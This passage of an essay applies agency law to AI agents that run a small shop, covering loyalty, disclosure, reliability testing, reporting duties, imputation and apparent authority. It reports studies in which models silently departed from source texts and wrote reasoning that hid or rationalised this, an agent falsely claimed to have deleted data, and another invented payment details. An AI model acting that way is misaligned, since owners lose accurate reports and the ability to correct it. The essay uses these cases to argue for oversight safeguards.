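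Agents have always been able to limit what they take on. A bookkeeper may tell clients that she doesn't handle cryptocurrency, so they know to arrange that work themselves or go elsewhere. She is disloyal only if she takes the work and secretly does it for someone else's benefit. In the same way, a developer that announces "this model doesn't sell fireworks" has offered a narrower service. If the agent turns down a fireworks order and tells the business owner why, the owner can make the sale herself.

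Disclosure separates this from a variation on Riedl and Desai's purchase example. An agent with a $500 limit buys the more expensive of two identical phonographs because its seller has committed to ending animal cruelty, which matches values the developer trained into the model. No one takes a commission, and many buyers might approve. Riedl and Desai still think this falls short of loyalty, and they are right if the agent says nothing, because it has spent the buyer's money on a cause she didn't choose. If it had shown her both prices and the reason for its preference, she could have decided for herself.

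Companies could abuse the distinction by presenting a commercial preference as a safety rule. A platform might let the agent buy only from "verified" suppliers and then charge suppliers for verification. The owner can ask whether the rule treats suppliers who pay the platform the same as those who don't, and whether the platform would keep the rule if it earned nothing from it. Some limits can't be fully public, because fraudsters who knew exactly which orders set off a fraud check could avoid it. The platform can still tell the owner that such checks exist and when one has blocked an order.

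### Disclosure, consent and an account of commissions

Before the owner signs up, the platform should give her a list of everyone who pays to influence what the agent buys, with the rates. The list has to include payments to the developer and the tool suppliers. The platform must collect this information because she has no contract with most of the companies involved. She should also be able to read every line of the system prompt that mentions a supplier or a brand.

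The owner should consent separately to each kind of arrangement, and the agent should work normally if she refuses. If the platform signs a deal with a wholesaler in the second week of her month away, the deal must not affect her purchases until she has agreed to it, and her silence doesn't count as agreement.

The most reliable protection is to hide the commissions from the model. Software can remove any mention of who pays the platform before the model compares offers, so the model doesn't know which wholesaler is the sponsor and can't deliberately favor it. This fails if the search tool has already dropped the cheaper offer, so the record of each purchase should include the tool's full results.

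The owner then needs an account of what the platform earned from her orders. For the shop, part of it might look like this:

| Order | Price paid | Lowest comparable offer | Extra cost to the shop | Commission to the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 items, wholesaler A | $492 | $480 | $12 | $19.68 |
| 20 items, wholesaler A | $400 | $400 | $0 | $16.00 |
| Paper bags | $60 | $60 | $0 | $0 |

The commission on the second order belongs in the account even though that order cost the shop nothing extra, because a human manager would have to hand it over too. If the platform follows the same rule, it credits her with the full $35.68 unless she has agreed to let it keep the money. She might well agree in return for a lower subscription fee, and she can use these figures to work out whether that is a good bargain.

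The platform writes this account about itself, so someone else has to be able to check it. An auditor could compare the reported commissions with the wholesaler's records and repeat a sample of the purchases with the sponsorship removed.

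## Care, reporting and accounts

Besides commissions, an absent owner relies on the agent to tell her what sold, what went wrong and how much money is left. She can correct only the mistakes she learns of. Suppose that in the second week of her month away, the wholesaler e-mails the shop to confirm Thursday's delivery. Four paragraphs down, the message warns that the battery in one batch of the shop's standard item can overheat, and asks shops to stop selling it. The agent opens the message to find the delivery date, notes it, keeps selling the item, and reports no problems in its weekly summary to the owner.

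A human manager who did this would have failed in two duties. Section 8.08 of the Restatement requires an agent to work carefully and competently, and section 8.11 requires an agent to pass on what the principal needs to know. Section 8.12 adds a duty to account for the principal's money and goods, which matters when someone needs a list of the customers who bought from that batch.

### A standard for the job

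Section 8.08 compares an agent with others who do similar work. The manager may have tried his best, but he still falls short if a competent shop manager would have read to the end of the e-mail. An agent who claims special skill must perform as well as someone who has it.

Cheong and colleagues point out that courts can make this comparison because licensing exams, malpractice cases, professional codes and insurers have built up a shared idea of competent work in each profession. AI agents have no equivalent. Benchmarks rank models, but an owner or a court can't use a high rank to determine what conduct is acceptable. This is a serious problem for a judge but less so for a designer, who can borrow the standard from the human job. The owner knows she would expect a manager to refund the right amount, reorder before the shelf is empty, and act on a safety notice the same day.

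The designer then has to check whether the agent meets that standard every time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One of their two benchmarks, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service, including refunds and cancellations. The other, GAIA, sets general research tasks. The team ran each task five times under the same conditions. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed the format of the data.

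Their measure of consistency scores each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of the task's runs that succeed. The agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36.

Two agents with the same 80% success rate can therefore score very differently. One handles the same 80% of tasks correctly on every run, so it scores 1. The other succeeds at each task on 80% of runs and scores 0.36. An owner can work with the first agent, because once she learns that it can't handle partial refunds, she can send those to a person. The second agent might get any refund wrong, so she can't tell in advance which ones to send.

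Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in all the models, including the newest. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, although the models became much more accurate. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models performed well when tools failed, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently. The newest models broke the airline's rules much less often than older ones, and severe violations were rare. In every model, however, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, the kind a shop owner would worry about most.

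These results come from two benchmarks, each run with one set of scaffolding. τ-bench supplied only 26 tasks after the team excluded those with known errors. Another language model judged the violations. The study left out hostile customers, so it provides little evidence about how an agent behaves under the kind of pressure the newsroom staff applied.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organizations set minimum scores before an agent leaves its pilot stage, and demand more of agents that work without a person checking them. For the shop, the platform could test each part of the job separately, with repeated runs and varied wording. If the agent gets 300 test refunds right in a row, the platform can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, because an agent with a 1% error rate would do this only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This assumes that the tests are independent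 and resemble real refunds. At 40 refunds a month, a 1% error rate means one wrong refund every two or three months, which most owners could accept more easily than missing one safety notice in a hundred.

### Reports that don't depend on the agent's judgment

The duty to report in section 8.11 covers facts that the manager knows, has reason to know or should know. The owner can tell him what she doesn't want to hear about. He also doesn't have to pass on a fact if doing so would break a stronger duty to someone else, such as a promise of confidentiality. Neither limit applies to the battery, so he has to tell the owner about it.

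A designer might tell the agent to report anything important and anything it is unsure about, but the second part requires the agent to recognize its own likely mistakes. Cheong and colleagues doubt that it can, citing studies in which models expressed high confidence in wrong answers. Rabanser and colleagues, who asked each model how confident it was after each task, have newer and more mixed evidence. Recent models are noticeably better calibrated, so when they claim 80% confidence they are right closer to 80% of the time. But an agent that succeeds at 80% of its jobs and reports 80% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, and the owner still can't tell which jobs to check. She needs the agent to report higher confidence on its successes than on its failures. Recent models have generally got better at this on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest got worse.

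It is safer to fix the events that trigger a report in advance and let ordinary software detect them where it can:

| Event | How the product detects it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier's message mentions a recall, a hazard or a batch number in stock | The mail software searches each message before the model receives it | The owner gets the original message at once, and the checkout stops selling the item |
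| A customer reports an injury | The mail and chat software search for likely words, and the model can also raise the alarm | The owner gets the customer's own words at once |
| The bank balance falls below $1,000 | The software reads the bank's records | The owner gets an alert the same day |
| A supplier raises a price by more than 10% | The software compares the new order with the last one | The order waits for the owner |
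| A job fails three times | The software counts the attempts | The agent stops, and the owner gets a list of what it tried |

The owner needs the original message because a model may change it in the retelling. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines cases in which three leading models departed from a source text they had been told to follow faithfully. GPT-4o's written reasoning typically discussed the document's structure and never mentioned the departure. A Claude Sonnet model more often argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it (65.1% of its reasoning traces). That reasoning looks responsible to anyone who hasn't seen the original instruction. An agent that similarly decided that a supplier was exaggerating could change "stop selling" to "some units may run warm".

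Word searches will produce false alarms, since suppliers also send advertisements for batteries. A second model could sort the doubtful messages, provided it can't hold back any that contain the number of a batch the shop has in stock. The owner also needs to know whether a week without reports means that nothing matched or that the search failed, so the mail software can email her every Sunday with the number of messages it searched and the number that triggered a report.

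### An agent's account of itself

The weekly summary is still useful for ordinary news, but several experiments give reasons not to rely on it. In trials by Shapira and colleagues, an agent assured a researcher that it had deleted certain names from its memory, and later told someone else that the record was gone. Cheong and colleagues explain that the agent had removed the names from a stored file but not from the text of the current session. They don't regard the false report as deliberate deception. The agent had failed to distinguish between the two places where it kept information, but a person who relied on its report was still misled.

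Agents are also poor at predicting their own costs, whereas a contractor can usually give a rough price for a renovation before he starts. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models forecast how many tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies usually charge, they would use on 500 programming tasks. Each model could inspect the code before making its forecast and starting the task.

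The best correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, so even the best forecasts accounted for only about 15% of the variation in cost. All eight models tended to underestimate. Two runs of the same task could differ in cost by a factor of up to 30, although the most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Spending more didn't reliably improve results. In the expensive runs, the agents often reopened and re-edited the same files. Agents also generally spent more on tasks that every model failed than on tasks that every model solved. Two older Claude models spent more than twice as much on forecasting as on the task itself, while GPT-5.2 spent less than 6%.

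Bai and colleagues think such forecasts could still give a rough early warning that a job will be expensive. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a later paper, uses a cheap probe to predict what a new programming task will cost. Neither study covers shopkeeping, where a typical job is probably shorter. But the cost of running the model can matter a great deal to a small business, and running Luna cost about as much as its shop took in as revenue. A cap on spending for the model's own use, which stops a job at the limit, protects the owner better than a forecast.

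The agent's reasons are harder to check than its costs. Even a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, can mislead. Cheong and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which the position of the correct option in the examples swayed models' answers, but the models gave plausible explanations that never mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (2026) recounts another test, in which researchers cut short or corrupted the reasoning of Claude models. How much the answers changed varied considerably from task to task.

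*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applied a finer version of this test to 16 models. It removed one reasoning step at a time and counted the step as unnecessary if the answer stayed the same. Most general-purpose models hardly depended on their written steps, which the paper calls decorative. But for OpenAI's o4-mini, which had special training in reasoning, 74% to 88% of the steps were necessary on five of six kinds of task. An unnecessary step isn't always false, since a model might answer a question it finds easy without writing anything. Still, the result suggests that some models' written reasoning is much better evidence than others'. An owner would struggle to find out which kind of model she has. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of tests on this question, and Anthropic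 and OpenAI measure it in different ways.

### Books the model doesn't keep

Under Section 8.12, an agent may not make the principal's property look like his own, may not mix it with anyone else's, and must keep and provide accounts of what he receives and pays out for her. Licht (2017), in *Lord Eldon Redux*, treats both accountability and fiduciary loyalty as responses to the agent knowing more than the principal. He finds this idea in the work of Lord Eldon, an early nineteenth-century English judge.

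The risk of mixing the owner's money with someone else's comes from the platform, since an AI business agent has no bank account of its own. If the platform collects the takings of 200 shops in one account, each owner depends on it to calculate her share correctly and to stay solvent. The owner's money should go straight into an account in her name, and the platform should bill her for its fees. The software should also insert the account number that customers see, and the model should be unable to write it. In Project Vend, Claudius gave customers payment details that it had made up.

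Ordinary software, not the model, should record every sale, payment and delivery as it happens. If the model writes the ledger, one misunderstanding can produce both a wrong refund and a matching wrong entry. Separate records let the owner compare figures from different sources without asking the agent. For example, a shop that starts the month with 30 items, receives 44, sells 58 and gives away 2 should have 14 left. If someone counts 11 on the shelf, three items that cost the owner $60 in total are missing. The sales records also show who bought items from a faulty batch.

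The model must not be able to edit or delete these records. If it can't, a reviewer can use the logs to answer most questions about what the agent did. The logs would have shown that the report of a deletion was false, because the names would still appear in the text sent to the model. Logs can't verify how many items are on a shelf, so a person or a sensor has to count them.

A log doesn't reveal the agent's reasons. It can show that the model received the battery warning at 9:14 and wrote a note about Thursday's delivery at 9:15, but not whether the model overlooked the warning or gave it too little weight. The fix might differ in each case. The platform can investigate by replaying the message with small changes, such as moving the warning to the first line, and checking whether the agent then reports it. These tests provide better evidence than the agent's own explanation, but someone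 has to notice the problem first.

### Explanations before action

Desai and Riedl want the agent to explain itself before any step it can't reverse, because an explanation is more useful while the owner can still change the outcome. They think this would also teach the agent a particular user's preferences, which general training can't do. The best time to explain is still an open research question, they acknowledge, because an agent that takes many steps could do so while planning, before carrying out the plan, after each step or only at the end.

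The proposal works best for someone who is sitting at her desk. The shop's owner went away so that she wouldn't have to supervise purchases. A simple way to weigh the two is to compare the cost of interrupting her, c, with the loss she is likely to prevent. If p is the chance that she would change the plan and L is what the change would save, the agent should ask when

p × L > c.

Suppose she values an uninterrupted quarter of an hour at $5. She would change perhaps one order for paper bags in a hundred, saving $20, so asking her about each order is worth 20 cents on average. She might refuse the new supplier's year-long contract half the time, saving $2,000, so asking about it is worth $1,000 on average. She would therefore want a call about the contract but not about the bags.

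The weak point is p, the probability that the agent has misunderstood the owner. The agent's own estimate of p depends on the self-knowledge that models lack, but the platform can use her past answers instead. If she has approved 30 orders in a row for ordinary stock, the platform can stop asking about those and keep asking about contracts. It should count only approvals of requests she had time to read, because an owner who gets 20 requests a day will soon press "yes" without looking.

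A good explanation may also persuade the owner too easily. Desai and Riedl cite research by Riedl and Upol Ehsan on explanations that lead people to trust a system more than they should. But an explanation given before a purchase, unlike one given afterwards, commits the agent to a plan. Software can fill in the price, supplier, contract length and cancellation cost, and the payment service can then release only a payment that matches what the owner approved. She then buys what she agreed to buy, even if the agent's real reason was different from the one it gave.

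When the battery warning arrives, the agent should take the item off sale without waiting for the owner's approval. Stopping sales for a day is easy to reverse and might cost the shop the $10 margin on a few sales, while waiting could cost much more.

### What the law takes the owner to know

Suppose one of the items overheats and burns a customer's table, and the owner truthfully says that nobody told her about the fault. That might not help her if a human manager had read the e-mail. Under the rule of imputation in section 5.03, the law treats a principal as knowing any fact that her agent knows or has reason to know, if the fact is material to the agent's duties.

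A principal can be charged with what an agent knows, even if the agent fails in his duty to tell her. *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* (DeMott, 2003) gives the example of Bernard, who buys land for Isabella, an art collector. He learns that Maisie has an unrecorded claim on the land but doesn't tell Isabella. Isabella takes the land subject to Maisie's claim, just as if she had known about it. The rule also covers facts the agent has reason to know. A seller's agent who sees small piles of sawdust around a house, and knows what they mean, has reason to know about the termites even if she never looks for them.

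DeMott justifies imputation mainly on the ground that agents often have reasons to keep quiet. Bernard may want his commission, or he may sense that Isabella would prefer not to know. Without imputation, principals would gain by employing discreet agents, and outsiders could rarely prove that the two had an understanding. Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* argues more broadly that people should not escape the consequences of their choices by using agents. This argument applies more easily to software because it doesn't depend on the agent having a motive. DeMott's still applies to the owner, who could switch off safety reports she would rather not receive.

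Section 5.04 makes an exception for an agent who acts against the principal, intending to serve only himself or someone else. If the wholesaler bribed the manager to hide the warning, the wholesaler can't claim that the owner knew about the fault. But the exception doesn't apply where an outsider who dealt with the owner in good faith needs protection, or where the owner knowingly keeps a benefit from what the agent did. The customer with the burned table could therefore still rely on the manager's knowledge. The exception wouldn't cover an agent that merely overlooked the warning, because that agent didn't intend to serve anyone but the principal.

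None of this applies directly to software that isn't legally an agent. In a forthcoming article, DeMott uses imputation to warn people who want the law to treat such software as an agent. *A Warning on Agentic AI*, Mik's (2026) review of the article, explains that the companies and people who develop or use such a system might then count as knowing all the material information it had processed, or perhaps could have inferred. For the shop, that would include every customer message and every supplier's small print. DeMott also sees a benefit for outsiders, who would no longer have to prove what a person behind an opaque system knew.

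Mik urges caution about that benefit. She argues that the doctrine concerns knowledge in human brains, and that it is debatable whether software can "know" anything. What a model has absorbed in training is also difficult to extract from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Her objection is strong for a fact that the model might have picked up from a web page years ago, but much weaker for the wholesaler's e-mail. The product has a copy of the message and a record of when the model received it, so a court could ask what a competent manager would have understood from that text, without deciding whether the model "knew" anything.

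The harder cases lie between these two. Ten customers may each mention, in separate chats, that the item gets hot. A human manager who heard all ten would have reason to know about the fault, but the model may never have had more than one of the complaints in its context window. The same model may also have read the wholesaler's warning while working for another shop. American courts mostly disregard where an agent learned a fact, reasoning that nobody can divide their mind into compartments, but they make an exception for another client's confidences. English courts give more weight to the source. In an 1884 case, a company did not count as knowing what its secretary had learned on the day of a relative's funeral. The English approach seems to suit software better, because a product can keep one shop's information separate from another's.

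The owner may be liable without imputation. DeMott notes that a person who owes a duty to outsiders, such as a duty to inspect a house before selling it, remains responsible if she leaves the job to an agent who doesn't do it. A shop with a duty to act on safety warnings would be in much the same position if it left its inbox to software.

Good logs could then be used against the owner, since they would prove that the warning arrived and when. She might be tempted to keep fewer logs or leave the alerts off. Someone who suspects bad news and avoids confirming it has what English judges call "blind-eye knowledge", after Lord Nelson, who held a telescope to his blind eye at Copenhagen to avoid seeing the signal to retreat.

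## Apparent authority, or when the owner is bound by what was never allowed

The shop's logs can prove what the owner told her agent, but customers never see them. If the agent sells a customer a $30 item for $15, he has a receipt and doesn't know that the owner had limited discounts to 10%. She may have to honor the sale anyway, under the rule of apparent authority. As Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) explains, this rule depends on what the outsider could reasonably believe about the agent. What the agent could reasonably believe about the owner's wishes determines its actual authority.

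### What the customer has to show

Apparent authority has four elements under section 2.03 of the American Law Institute's Restatement. The owner must have said or done something that presents the agent as hers. The customer must believe that the agent has authority to make the deal, and that belief must be reasonable and traceable to what the owner said or did.

An owner can create apparent authority without saying anything to the customer directly. Ham, in *Apparent Authority Agency Law*, gives the example of a principal who places an agent in a position that usually carries certain powers. A shop cashier, for instance, can presumably sell what is on the shelves. An owner does much the same when she puts an AI business agent on her website and connects it to the checkout. Past dealings count too. If she has paid a wholesaler for three of the agent's $800 orders without complaint, the wholesaler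 can reasonably assume that the fourth is authorized, whatever limit she has privately set.

Whether a customer can reasonably believe that an agent has authority depends on the deal. Shops often sell things at half price, so a customer has little reason to doubt a $15 price on a $30 item. An offer to sell him the shop's delivery van for $15 should make him suspicious.

Apparent authority depends on the owner's conduct, so an agent's claims about itself cannot create it. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, states that apparent agency can never arise solely from the alleged agent's acts. A manager who exaggerates his powers to a supplier therefore does not expand his apparent authority. In a chat window, the owner's conduct is harder to separate from the agent's. The heading "Ask our store manager" comes from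 the owner or her platform, and the message "I can approve any discount" comes from the model, but the customer sees both on the same screen under the shop's name.

Unlike section 2.03, the instruction also includes the question of whether the person relied on the appearance of authority to his detriment. The difference could matter for a promise such as "I'll hold ten for you at $20 until Friday." A customer who accepted it and then turned down another seller has relied on it. A customer who only accepted it has a claim under the Restatement's definition, but a weaker one under the instruction.

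Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. Under section 3.11, it ends only when the outsider can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has actual authority. If an owner cancels her agent's credentials, the agent can no longer make payments, but a supplier who has dealt with it for months and hasn't been told of the cancellation may still be entitled to rely on its e-mails.

### Why the owner carries the risk

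Part of the reason, according to Desai and Riedl, is that principals could otherwise keep the good deals and disown the rest. Singapore Law Watch adds that if only actual authority counted, outsiders would have to make inquiries before each deal, and might want a formal resolution from a company's board. If each of the shop's 40 daily customers had to spend five minutes confirming a price with the owner, she would be on the telephone for more than three hours a day. She could instead spend a few minutes once setting a price floor in the checkout.

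The owner also chose the agent and keeps the profit when it trades well. But the owner isn't always the one best placed to prevent a bad sale. A customer who sends 140 messages to wear the agent down could have prevented it more easily than anyone, by stopping. The test of reasonable belief can take this into account, since a customer who had to push that hard for a price has grounds to suspect that the owner wouldn't approve it. Haggling alone isn't grounds for suspicion, because many owners let their staff bargain.

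### Other routes to the owner or the agent

Apparent authority requires some conduct by the owner that presents the agent as hers. Without it, an outsider may still have an estoppel claim under section 2.05. Suppose a fraudster opens a chat page in the shop's name and collects deposits. The owner had no part in it, but a customer tells her about the page and she does nothing for two weeks. People who pay deposits during that time may be able to recover from her, because she knew of the false belief and took no reasonable steps to correct it. They must also have changed their position to their detriment, and paying a deposit would meet that requirement.

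An owner can also accept a deal that didn't bind her at first. DeMott's *Ratification* describes this as a principal's unilateral expression of assent to an agent's earlier unauthorized act. The act then binds the principal as if the agent had acted with actual authority, without any further action by the customer.

Sometimes the outsider doesn't know that there is an owner. Suppose the shop's AI agent orders stock under an invented name, Sam Porter, and the wholesaler thinks Sam is buying for himself. If Sam were a human manager with authority to order, he and the owner would both be liable on the contract under section 6.03. Desai and Riedl explain that the wholesaler could assess only Sam's ability to pay, so it may hold him to the deal. Sam would also be liable under section 6.02 if the wholesaler knew he was acting for someone else but not for whom. A language model can't pay, so the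 wholesaler couldn't collect from the only party whose credit it had considered.

The wholesaler can still pursue the owner if it finds her. Under section 2.06, an undisclosed principal cannot rely on instructions that give the agent less authority than an outsider would reasonably have expected had the principal been disclosed. The owner might therefore be liable for a $600 order of ordinary stock despite her private $500 limit. Riedl and Desai call the outsider's ignorance of the principal the "disclosure problem", and want developers to treat disclosing the principal to outsiders as part of training a model to be honest.

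Outsiders who deal with a human agent have one more protection. Under section 6.10, someone who makes a contract in another's name implicitly promises that he has the power to do so. If he lacks that power, he owes the outsider damages unless the principal is liable or ratifies the deal. Ham's *Breach of Warranty of Authority* notes that this applies even to an agent who honestly thought he had authority.

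This promise is worth nothing when it comes from an AI business agent. A customer who loses a claim against the owner of an ordinary shop can turn to the manager. If an AI runs the shop, the customer can turn only to the platform, with which they have no contract. Judges might respond by deciding doubtful cases against the owner.

### The airline's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot had written. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot advised that a passenger could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days after the ticket was issued. The same message linked to a page on which the airline ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused.

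Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission." It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

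The ruling is about negligent misrepresentation, a tort, and not about apparent authority. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that the information was wrong, that the airline had been careless about it, and that relying on it had caused a loss. The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees, in Canadian dollars. (Its own figures for the fares and taxes come to $670.88. Two of its sums are $10 out.)

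*Moffatt* is a weak precedent because small-claims rulings don't bind American courts and Air Canada never produced the contract terms it wanted to rely on. In an e-mail to other legal academics five days after the ruling, titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. It also doesn't settle the shop's most common dispute, in which the agent has promised a customer a $15 price and he hasn't yet bought anything. He has lost little that a tort claim could compensate, so he needs a contract.

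### One entity or two

DeMott doesn't regard AI systems as agents in law, but she thinks apparent authority could be useful. In Mik's account of DeMott's forthcoming article, the doctrine could provide "anchor points for liability" when someone presents a tool to outsiders as having authority to deal with them. Section 2.03 leaves some room for this because it covers "an agent or other actor" and doesn't require a real agency relationship.

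Mik objects that apparent authority may be redundant, since a person who uses a tool is liable for what it does anyway. Mik also argues that the doctrine presupposes an outsider who sees two entities, a principal and someone acting for her. Mik doubts that a shopper on Amazon would distinguish the company from its bot, and points out that the tribunal in *Moffatt* treated the airline's chatbot and website as one. The doctrine would fit even worse if the tool worked unseen in the background, or if two AI agents dealt only with each other.

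Whether customers see one entity or two probably depends on how the owner presents the software. Few people would think of a search box as somebody's representative, but many of Andon Market's customers would say they had dealt with Luna, the manager, and not with the owner.

Mik's argument about redundancy works well when the customer has no reason to doubt the deal, because both theories then make the owner liable. When he does have a reason, the theories can give different results. Suppose the shop posts a 10% limit and the agent writes, "I can make an exception for you today." If the law treats the agent like a manager, it can't extend its own authority by saying so, and the limit stands. If the law treats it as part of the shop's website, both the notice and the exception are the shop's own statements, and the exception is more recent. Treating the software as a tool could therefore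 protect the owner less than treating it as something like an agent.

American courts haven't settled the matter. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects businesses with AI agents on their websites to face the argument that the agent's representations are the company's own. It sees the same uncertainty when a customer uses an AI shopping assistant, which may place an order the customer never wanted. In that case the shop is the third party, and its owner would argue that the customer's choice of settings gave the assistant apparent authority.

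### Contracts that nobody read

Under the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute, a customer who wants to enforce the $15 price doesn't have to prove that anyone at the shop knew about the sale. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person's review. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or the resulting terms. A program and a person can also form one. According to the official comment, the necessary intention comes from the way people program and use the machine, which answers the objection that a machine has no intentions.

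Despite its name, an electronic agent is not an agent in the Restatement's sense. Under the comments, it is a tool, and the person who uses it is generally responsible for the results because a tool has no will of its own. But the drafters foresaw programs that could act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts free to interpret the definition in light of them.

Under Section 14, an owner can't argue that there was no contract because she was on a beach, but she can still try to argue that the $15 price was a mistake and that the customer knew it. The section doesn't determine whether that price was binding. The ordinary law of contract governs the terms, and the comment specifically preserves the law of mistake.

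### A price 250 times the market rate

That argument failed on much more extreme facts in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, where B2C2 traded with software that computed prices from other people's orders. A B2C2 director had programmed the software to sell ether, another cryptocurrency, at a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per unit if there were too few orders to compute a price from.

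In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update its trading program, which lost its source of outside prices. This led to 13 trades in which B2C2 sold ether at about 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market rate was about 0.04. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract. Quoine's terms described a completed order as irreversible. Quoine had mentioned in a separate risk statement on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court found no term in the contract that allowed it to cancel these trades. Quoine also could not rely on the defense of mistake. *Algorithmic Contracts* explains that this defense requires one side to be mistaken about a fundamental term and the other to know it. According to Asia Law Network, the majority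 thought the buyers had been wrong about how the platform worked, not about a term of the contract.

The court also had to decide whose knowledge counted when two programs had made the deal, and it chose the programmer's. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, the test is whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept such an offer, and whether he acted to take advantage of that. His knowledge counts from the time he writes the program until the contract is made.

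The court considered it significant that B2C2's software was deterministic. The same input always produced the same output, so its programmer could in principle work out what it would do. But nobody at the shop, the platform or the developer could have predicted the exact conversation that ended in a $15 sale, so it is less clear whose state of mind a court should examine there. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* addresses that question for Singapore.

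A court can ask what a human customer knew when he made an offer. If he uses a program to offer half price to a thousand shops, hoping that one of their agents will accept by mistake, the Singapore test asks what the person who wrote or ran the program knew. That person would probably reply that some shops deliberately accept half price to clear old stock. An offer of $1 would be harder to defend. American courts would apply their own rules on mistake but face the same difficulty.

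### Four sales at $15

Desai and Riedl imagine a business owner whose software sells her product for half its value. The shop's $30 item would then sell for $15, and the shop would lose $5 if the sale stands. If the sale doesn't stand, the customer returns the item and gets his $15 back, or pays what the item is worth if he has already used it.

| Version of the sale | Who probably bears the $5 | How sure the law is |
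|---|---|---|
| The customer knows nothing of the 10% cap | The owner | Fairly sure, for a human manager or for software |
| The shop has posted the cap | The customer | Fairly sure for a human manager if the customer saw the notice, doubtful for software |
| The customer got the price with a forged document | The customer | Sure, though the owner may never find him |
| The owner learns of the sale and keeps the money | The owner | Sure if she knew all the facts and approved, less so if she merely kept quiet |

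The uninformed customer wins on either theory. The owner put the agent in charge of selling, and half price is an ordinary promotion, so he could reasonably believe the agent was authorized to offer it. If the software is only her tool, she made the offer herself. She can't recover the $5 from the software as she might from a human manager, and her contract with the platform may well exclude such losses.

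Whether the software counts as a manager or as part of the website matters most when the owner has posted a cap. Her position is better if the notice was next to the chat box than if it was on a terms page the customer never opened. It is worse if her checkout then accepted the $15, since the checkout is also hers and appeared to confirm the exception.

A customer who forges a letter from the owner knows she never approved the price, so he has no honest belief for the law to protect. The same would have been true of the newsroom staff who forged the board's documents. The case is harder if a customer finds a forged coupon online and thinks it is real. The owner didn't issue the coupon, so it can't create apparent authority by itself. But she gave the agent the job of checking coupons, and the customer could reasonably rely on the agent's acceptance, so she would probably bear the loss.

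The owner can lose a defense by keeping the money. Suppose the customer had seen the posted cap, so the owner could have undone the sale. If her weekly report lists "1 item, $15, limit $27" and she decides to let the sale stand, she ratifies it. She doesn't ratify it if she saw only a bank deposit of $615 for the day, because she didn't know about the $15 sale. Nor does she ratify it if she knew the price but not that the customer had forged a letter to get it, because she still lacked an important fact.

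How much the owner must do to ratify the act is less certain. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification* requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" with full knowledge of the relevant events. Frankfurt Kurnit describes the rule more loosely, as knowingly accepting the benefits of an unauthorized act. An owner who reads the report and leaves the $15 in her account for a month would probably meet the second standard but might not meet the first.

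### What the product needs

A limit in the system prompt protects the owner's margin by preventing many bad sales. Once a bad sale has happened, though, the limit doesn't help her legal position, because it can't have affected what a customer who never saw it believed. To protect herself legally, she needs to tell customers about the limit before they buy.

Posting the 10% cap invites every customer to ask for 10%. If all 40 daily customers asked and received it, the shop would give up $3 on each sale, or $120 a day. A sale at $15 gives up $15 against the full $30 price, so the notice would have to prevent more than eight such sales a day to leave the shop better off. A better notice tells customers how to recognize a valid price without revealing how low the price can go: "Discounts are valid only with a quotation number from our checkout. Nothing in this chat can change that." Ordinary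 software should display the notice beside the box where the customer types, and the checkout should refuse a lower price without a quotation number. A clause on a separate page might protect the owner as little as the risk statement protected Quoine.

The agent's title should match its powers. "Store manager" suggests someone who can settle a complaint or cut a price, and "purchasing director" suggests someone who can sign a year-long supply contract, while "ordering assistant" suggests less authority than either. A modest title won't decide a lawsuit, but it has no downside for the owner, and an impressive one could be used as evidence against her. The agent should also give the shop's name in every order so that wholesalers don't think it is buying for itself.

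Suppliers need a way to check what the agent may do. Desai and Riedl argue that software can do this more reliably than the law, which depends on human agents to tell outsiders the truth. The shop could publish a short record at its own web address, which the model can't edit:

- the shop's legal name and the owner's contact details
- what the agent may buy, and up to what amount per order
- the longest commitment it may accept
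- the date on which its authority ends

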